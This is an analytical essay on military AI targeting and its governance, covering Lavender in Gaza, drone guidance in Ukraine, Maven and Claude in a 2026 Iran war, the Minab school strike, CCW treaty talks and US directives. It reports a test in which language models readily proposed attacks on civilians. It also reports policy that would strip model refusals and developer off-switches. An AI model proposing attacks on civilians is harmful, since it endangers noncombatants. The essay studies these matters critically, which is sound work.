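The difference between models may be the most useful result. A ministry that buys one model over another is also choosing how readily its software will propose an attack on civilians, and probably no commander will have made that decision. This fits Bode's argument about design, since the officer who later reviews the proposals would find the chosen model's suggestions normal without ever seeing what the other model would have suggested.

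The figures do not predict how an army's system would behave. Drinkall tested models as their developers released them to the public, but armies adapt theirs. The models also acted as heads of state with nobody reviewing their choices, whereas real military software usually advises an officer. All three models are now well behind the best ones. The test is easy to repeat on newer models, and an army could run it before each purchase and update.

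### Gaza

The best-known account of AI targeting in practice is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 into Lavender, an Israeli program that scores people in Gaza as suspected militants. It was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the program about 90% accurate, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

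At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were misidentified. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. That was a human decision that better software would not have changed.

The Israeli army denies much of this. It says it has no AI system that identifies militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has a reason to defend its conduct. Logs might settle the dispute, but the army has not released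 any.

If the officers are right, a check on several hundred names came to be treated as standing permission within weeks. In their account, the pace of the work reduced human control to 20 seconds, and each officer could see colleagues doing the same. This required no change to the law of war and no announcement of a new standard.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has changed the pilot's role more than any doctrine has. With terminal guidance, the pilot of a small attack drone selects a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At that rate, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of about seven.

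The pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack once the link is lost. That is a small loss when the target is a tank a few seconds away, and soldiers have long used missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The loss matters more when the software takes over earlier. If a drone locks on from several kilometres away, civilians may enter the area before it strikes. A drone that searches for its own target does not need the pilot to choose one, and Ukraine says Russia's V2U drone already works this way.

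Bode's theory suggests that this kind of drift will occur, with each version removing a little more human control than the last and nobody seeing a line to defend. The war offers some support for this, but its evidence about civilians is limited. A higher hit rate shows that drones reach what the pilot or the software selected. That can spare bystanders whom a stray drone would have killed, but it does not protect a family in a car that the pilot mistook for a military one. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer said in March 2026 that a strike on an Iranian school had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

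### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and includes AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said its forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

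The first figure works out at one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and planners had prepared some targets years in advance, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. But someone has to keep the files on targets prepared in advance up to date. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* summarises a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which increased the number of files to maintain.

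Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to confirm that the proposed targets are legitimate. He also thinks that leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for victory. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. The number of targets struck is therefore a poor measure even of military success, though it is the one AI makes easiest to increase.

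Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports, Oliverio reports. Their warning covered both weapons that choose their own targets and software that identifies and recommends targets. This matters for the United States because Directive 3000.09 largely does not cover such software.

### The school in Minab

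On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 182 dead. Within two weeks, the US military had preliminarily concluded that American forces carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its full investigation in late November.

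The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building was inside the base until a wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the missile had been aimed at the school. If the missile went where its crew sent it, the failure lay in choosing the target. The mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

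Two reports explain how that could have happened. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody saw it because the relevant systems did not communicate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites CNN's sources, who say that the targeting database also carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

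So one person knew about the building but could not stop the strike. The people who could have stopped it did not know about the building, and they did not act on a warning that they were missing this information. A rule requiring human approval of each strike would not have changed the outcome.

### What is known about AI's part

The evidence on AI is weaker and partly contradictory. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on ordinary human failings. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline overstates the findings. Bloomberg also reported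 that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. A program reading a database that still lists the school as a naval building may well recommend it as a target, and a human planner reading the same entry could have made the same mistake. AI could have made things worse by producing so many targets that nobody looked closely, or by replacing analysts who would have. To know whether it did, investigators would have to establish what people saw on their screens and what they would have done without Maven, but nothing published so far settles the question.

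Even less is known about Claude's role. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes a larger role, in which Claude and other tools generate and rank targets. Neither account reports that Claude played a part in the decision to strike the school.

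Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called the strike terrible, but described it as "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines", which concern fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He said that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The red lines quotation appears in RT's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*. RT is a Russian state outlet, but Paul (2026), in *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*, gives almost the same words from an Indian broadcaster.

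The Next Web objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used a model can't know whether it obeyed a principle. That is a fair objection to the word "obeyed", but Amodei's narrower claim holds up better, since helping an officer choose targets does not cross a line drawn at full autonomy. That line covers little, however. It would permit Claude to help nominate every target in a war as long as someone approved each one, and it sets no minimum for how long that person must look or what the screen must show. In this respect Anthropic, one of the developers most willing to refuse the Pentagon, was using the same thin definition of human control as the military.

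### Can AI make war more accurate?

The military case for AI starts with how badly people perform without it. Tired analysts miss things, files go out of date and messages fail to arrive. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary whom Drinkall quotes, expects AI to make commanders' decisions more accurate as well as faster. Amodei also argues for military AI on grounds of deterrence.

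Minab is one of the better illustrations of this case. The school had a website, and satellite images showed a wall between it and the base. A program that compared every target with public maps and recent images could have flagged the discrepancy in seconds and done the same for thousands of sites, which no team of analysts could do in the last week before a war. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

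Evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm in actual operations is much harder to find. The figures that armies publish mostly concern speed and volume. In one of the few public comparisons of accuracy, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software, which fell below 30% in snow. AI has improved greatly since then, so those numbers are probably out of date, but no army has published newer ones from the battlefield.

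Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017, and reports that harm rose. This increase is weak evidence that AI was to blame, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming the military's own claims.

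Lewis told O'Connor that part of the gap exists because militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. Closing the gap would also require militaries to study their mistakes, and the response to Minab has been slow. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not requested a standard review, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would have gone through all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources call the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike, and say that Central Command had locked away interviews that might have helped officers who were still choosing targets. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the standard review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

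While that investigation stays unpublished, officers elsewhere have no finding that the review before Minab was inadequate, and they will keep treating similar reviews as normal. Central Command's new checks could change what they consider normal. That depends largely on whether a discrepancy stops a strike until someone resolves it or only adds another warning that a commander in a hurry can bypass.

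## How international negotiations produce or block rules

Armies at war can within weeks change what counts as human control. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they agreed to keep drafting until 2028. The CCW's 128 parties include China, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

### How the CCW works

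States adopted the CCW in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework whose rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in five protocols. States adopted the latest protocol in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let others adopt one on autonomous weapons and then decline to join.

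The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Many other forums, unlike the CCW, let a majority settle disputes, at least over procedure. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus at the CCW began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement.

Under a consensus rule, if each of the 128 parties had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, and each decided independently, the proposal would pass only 28% of the time. Real governments consult one another, so this figure only illustrates how easily a widely supported proposal can fail. Consensus also makes opposition hard to measure, because a government that dislikes a proposal can avoid blame by staying silent if it expects another to object.

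The consensus rule can make powerful states more willing to accept an agreement. China, Russia and the United States all accepted the protocol on blinding lasers, which they might not have done if a majority had written it over their objections.

### The text before the conference

In 2023 the parties to the CCW told a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The CCW's annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5*.

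The experts' chair told a United Nations meeting that they had adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The experts reached agreement only after American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened provisions that most others supported, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). In March the American delegation had reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care", which would have let a commander meet the standard by being sincere.

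The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, judged that the elements captured much of what the experts had discussed. But it warned that any binding treaty would need several more elements (ICRC, 2026).

Two proposals for the next stage followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. His version gave opponents an extra year, but states would still negotiate and produce a protocol, which mattered most to the seven countries.

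### The week in Geneva

Russia first held up two smaller CCW meetings, on 12 and 13 November, by demanding limits on when observers could speak. Its target was the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not always act together.

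The same dispute disrupted the opening of the Seventh Review Conference on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Even so, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. Delegates then argued over the wording in private. The table is based on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

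| When | Text under discussion | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on both the task and the result |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | The expectation of substantial new rules |
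| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol | The certainty of a binding treaty, then the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

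Løvold favours a treaty, and much of this happened where reporters could not watch. But The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the last step to AFP, saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Løvold attributes the final objections to Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A lack of instructions can help a delegation in bargaining, because other countries' delegates cannot persuade someone to agree who has no authority to do so.

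Dropping "negotiate" from the Geneva mandate probably matters less than the campaigners feared. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, at Russia's own suggestion, and states adopted a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument. The campaigners therefore lost more when "protocol" was removed, hours before the argument over "negotiate" ended.

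The majority kept making concessions because it had more to lose if the talks failed. The experts' mandate expired in 2026, so without a new one the CCW's work on autonomous weapons would have stopped. Russia could accept that outcome because it wanted no new law, while supporters of a treaty would have had nothing to show for more than ten years of talks. A state in Russia's position can keep demanding concessions until the text is barely better for the other side than no agreement. Its opponents can resist only if they can pursue a treaty in another forum.

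### What the new mandate allows

JURIST reports that the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can therefore object while the experts draft, when they make their recommendation, and when the parties decide whether to adopt it. A party can also object to the agenda, as Russia did in November.

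Thöni called the result a significant achievement and said it proved that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a divided world, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Swiss also pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable.

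This defence has some support, because the 2023 mandate required the experts to produce elements of an instrument, while the new one requires the instrument itself and has an end date. Thöni expects them to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with restrictions. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes one diplomat as telling reporters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". But the step is small, because the new mandate, like the old one, leaves open whether the text will be binding. Two years is also a long time compared with the pace of the war in Ukraine.

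### How many states want a treaty

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the most widely quoted count from the conference, which includes both states that support a binding instrument and states that are open to negotiating one. The coalition campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters reported a similar figure of about 100. If all 98 are CCW parties, they make up 77% of the membership and exceed the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority.

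Fewer states are ready to negotiate from a specific text than support a binding treaty in general. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point backed a binding treaty. By September, only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, and some of these had not explicitly supported a binding treaty. Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, which is a bare majority of the convention's members. Opposition is also more common among the governments that speak most. Of the 26 that spoke most at the experts' March session, 13 supported a binding treaty, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

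The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, and Russia wants open-ended discussion and no new law. Israel also opposed the majority's proposal. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

China's position is less clear. It supports a ban in principle, but only on weapons so uncontrollable that few armies would want them. It was not among the five states that voted against treaty talks at the UN in October, and according to reports from Geneva, Russia and the United States were the states that weakened the text. China may have been content with the majority's proposal, or it may have let other states object to it.

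### Is existing law enough?

Russia and its opponents agree that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it gives clear enough answers. Russia contends that it does, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most governments at the conference replied that the law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. In a 2023 joint appeal, the UN and ICRC argued that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views on how the general rules apply.

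Tan's drone swarm, which hunts down tanks after they scatter, shows a gap in the law. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't specify how long a commander's approval of an attack lasts or how large an area it covers. A treaty or a national military manual could limit both, but the government that wrote the manual could loosen those limits in the first week of a war.

The UN and ICRC proposed two bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and one on those that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient is persuasive for unpredictable weapons, because an attack whose effects nobody can limit is probably already illegal as indiscriminate. A treaty would mostly make that explicit. The argument fails for weapons that target people. Existing law lets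 an army kill enemy fighters with any lawful weapon and does not clearly forbid software from selecting them, so a ban would be new law.

This is why delegates spent part of the conference on the verbs "clarify" and "codify". A text that only codifies existing law could include the first ban but would have little room for the second. A narrow text might even make matters worse if governments treated everything it left out as permitted.

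### Votes at the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, whose 193 members first vote on disarmament resolutions in the First Committee. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but the votes on them record where governments stand.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
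| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The ICRC saw the 2023 result as a sign of momentum, but support has hardly moved since. The dip in 2025 came mostly because eight fewer states voted than the year before. Over the same period the request became more demanding. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in 2026 they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", so keeping the same majority was harder than it appears from the vote counts. The 2026 call did not require the instrument to be binding, which helps explain why 163 states voted for it when far fewer pressed for a binding protocol in Geneva three weeks later.

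The United States moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them, alongside Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia in 2026. American policy changed less than the votes did, because the Biden administration also opposed a new treaty and the texts it voted for were milder. The larger change is that the United States no longer votes for a process whose result it dislikes.

The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked in consensus negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly a few days later, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try the same in 2028, provided that the experts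 have produced a text worth adopting by then. Because the experts work by consensus, Russia and the United States can try to prevent them from producing one.

### Summits and declarations

Even a strong CCW protocol would leave out much of military AI, because the talks cover only autonomous weapons. Programs that propose targets, such as Maven and Lavender, would fall outside it.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover such programs, but they produce only voluntary commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in The Hague in February 2023. The ICRC took the first summit as evidence of an "appetite for political action", and the United States and China both endorsed the summit's call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action".

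At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, which set out 20 principles. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. Ukraine's support is notable because it is fighting with partly autonomous drones, though it did not give up any weapons by signing.

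Both leading AI powers did not endorse REAIM's 2026 principles, even though the principles were not binding. This counts against the common hope that governments will accept voluntary rules first and binding ones later. A government may refuse even a voluntary text if it expects critics to cite the text against it or others to build a treaty on it.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is voluntary, and American diplomats still recommend measures of this kind in place of a treaty.

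The declaration's standing is now doubtful. Its value depended on American leadership, and the Trump administration has since declined to endorse the similar REAIM text and voted against the UN resolutions. Because the declaration is voluntary, the administration could also stop following it without withdrawing or telling anyone. Armies may still keep practices that serve their own interests, such as testing, even if the declaration lapses.

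### A treaty without the major powers

In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president said that the November conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. The models for such a process are the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing governments negotiated without waiting for others to join.

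Sceptics argue that a treaty without the leading military powers would change little, because it would not bind the American, Russian or Israeli forces whose weapons prompted the talks. Ukraine, which depends on armed drones, would have good reason to stay out too, and the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that other neighbours of Russia might do the same.

Supporters expect a treaty to influence even states that never join. The best precedent is the landmine treaty's apparent influence on the United States, which never joined. But this kind of influence relies on stigma, which requires visible evidence. Campaigners can photograph a mine and the child it injured, but a photograph of a drone strike can't show that no human decided to attack.

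A treaty could also bind suppliers, because bans of this kind usually forbid members to help anyone make the weapon. That would cover companies in member states that sell to armies elsewhere. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them and cited the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales, although the United States had never joined the ban. The supply of parts for autonomous weapons would be harder to cut off than the supply of cluster bombs, because the same camera, chip and recognition software can go into a farm drone. The company that designed the chip reportedly found in Russia's V2U is American, so it would be outside the treaty unless the United States joined.

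The effect on allies looks weaker still. Most NATO members had banned cluster munitions by 2023, when the United States sent large numbers of them to Ukraine. The treaty banning these weapons lets its members fight alongside countries that use them, a concession that several American allies insisted on. A treaty on autonomous weapons with a similar clause would keep Belgian or Irish forces from using them but would put little pressure on an American commander in the same coalition.

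The behaviour of Russia and the United States is some evidence for the supporters' view that a protocol would affect even states that stay out of it. Both could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then refused to join, yet both worked for months to weaken it. They presumably expected it to harm their reputation, their sales or their position in arguments about what the law requires of everyone. The evidence is limited, however, because objecting takes little effort in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

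A treaty without the major powers would probably restrain its members in peacetime and discourage some suppliers, but it would do little for civilians in the wars where armies now use these weapons. It might still change what those powers would accept. After other states banned cluster munitions in 2008, the United States, Russia and China, which had refused a full ban, backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980.

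About 50 governments rejected that protocol in 2011, mostly members of the full ban who thought it would legitimise newer cluster munitions. This time the consensus rule helped them, because it let them block the proposal. They protected the stronger norm but gave up a binding limit on the three countries that had stayed outside the ban. If an outside treaty on autonomous weapons ever leads the major powers to make a similar offer, its members will have to decide whether to accept a weaker rule in order to bind those powers.

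## How US orders and contracts set the limits

The limits on American forces come mostly from documents that a single official can sign, while diplomats in Geneva keep drafting until 2028. Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued the main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and a later deputy, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version in January 2023. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered new terms to be added to AI contracts, and in June President Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive. None of these actions required a vote in Congress. Recent orders refer to the Department of War, a secondary title that the Pentagon has used since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

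### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officers can exercise that judgment when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, so nobody has to approve each target.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, is more specific about design. Engineers must test weapons against an enemy who adapts, and operators need a clear display and a clear way to switch functions off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. That rule would help with the drone swarm in Tan's example, which hunts down tanks after they scatter. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a wide search lasting all afternoon would comply if the commander intended it.

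Some weapons must also pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition reviews it in place of the one for research. The table applies these rules to some invented systems.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
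| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | It selects and engages targets without further human input |
| The same drone, adapted to attack very different targets | Yes, again | The first approval doesn't cover the new targets |
| A gun that picks out missiles approaching a base while an operator watches | No | Supervised local defence against objects is exempt |
| The same gun, set to pick out approaching people | Yes | The exemption covers only "materiel" targets |
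| A missile that steers itself to a target a pilot chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A program that proposes targets to an officer | No | It is not a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply |
| Software that attacks enemy computer networks | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |

The exemption for missile defence is easy to justify because a crew may have only seconds to respond. The exclusion of targeting programs is harder to defend. When officials wrote the first version in 2012, they could reasonably assume that the dangerous decisions would be made inside the weapon, but in the Iran war many were made in a database and on a screen.

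Outsiders can't check how officials apply these categories. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes a briefing where an official gave campaigners much the same answer. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

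Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials but, like the original, banned no weapon. The Pentagon sometimes describes its policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the purpose of the senior review is to approve weapons that can attack without a human in the loop.

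### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In an AI strategy sent to the department's commanders and agency heads, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

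The Pentagon can quickly change the rules for a whole industry through its contracts. No law obliges an AI company to sell to the Pentagon, but any company that wants to must accept its terms. Officials can write one paragraph and repeat it in each new contract, while a statute with the same effect would need majorities in both houses of Congress.

It is unclear how many companies have accepted the clause. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight AI companies' systems on classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which doesn't give the terms.

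The clause doesn't by itself oblige the developer to build a model that will do everything the government asks. If a developer has trained its model to refuse to name people as targets, the Pentagon may have permission to use it for that purpose but still not get the names.

Hegseth also loosened internal limits by ordering a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that don't come from statute. Those requirements include Directive 3000.09, for which the memorandum makes no exception. It is uncertain whether the board could waive the directive's senior review, because the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. The under secretary for research, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

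Hegseth has also given instructions for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and has made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. There is a decent case for this because newer models tend to make fewer mistakes, but a test of one model is weak evidence about its replacement. The directive requires engineers to test changes to a weapon, but doesn't cover the program that proposes targets to an officer. That program could run on one model in March and another in April, and the officer might still trust it because it did well in March.

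### What the buying process asks for

If the directive doesn't cover targeting programs, the rules for buying software might still require human oversight. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the process the Pentagon uses for most software. They traced two hypothetical programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the plans a buying office has to write. At each step they recorded whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI system needs.

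The guidance consistently covered general cybersecurity and building software in modules. It was weak or missing on training data, tracing a model's history, when to retrain a model, and what to do when its performance declines. Requirements for human oversight were mostly in supplementary documents outside the core process, so each office had to interpret them for itself. Lugo and Davis expect those interpretations to be inconsistent.

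In the running example, the office buying the officer's program would have to write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. It could perhaps finish all of these without deciding what evidence the screen will show or how long the officer will have for each target. A careful manager would find the supplementary guidance and add those requirements, but one who was behind schedule might not.

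This was a desk exercise with an imaginary programme, so it provides evidence of what the rules require but little evidence of what buying offices do, and some may do much more. Lugo and Davis also compiled their list of documents in November 2025, before Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the January memorandum. That instruction makes the gap more worrying, because offices can ignore advice without a waiver. Lugo and Davis propose writing the missing controls into the standard documents and adding a separate route for AI within the existing process.

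The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and had a $13.4 billion portfolio for autonomy and AI the following year. The second figure covers more kinds of system, so comparing the two overstates the growth.

### NSPM-11 clause by clause

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, made some of these preferences presidential policy and extended them to the intelligence agencies. It goes further than the January memorandum by barring suppliers from disabling a system the forces depend on, or from altering one without approval.

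The White House text forbids even the capability to do this, so a company could violate it by keeping an off switch that it never uses. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, which gives agencies a reason to demand copies that they run themselves. The military has a good argument for this, because an update released during a battle could change how a targeting program behaves. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault would also have to wait for approval before fixing it.

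The clause is less clear about refusals that the developer trained into the model before delivery. These refusals don't alter the system after delivery, but they do prevent some uses. Trump also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agency that read both requirements broadly could demand a version with the refusals removed.

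The penalty for repeated breaches is the loss of government work, and it also applies to subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract for default or for convenience. Termination for default blames the company and may leave it paying part of the cost of a replacement, while termination for convenience requires no fault. The government could already end most contracts for convenience, so the main change is that officials are now instructed to use this power.

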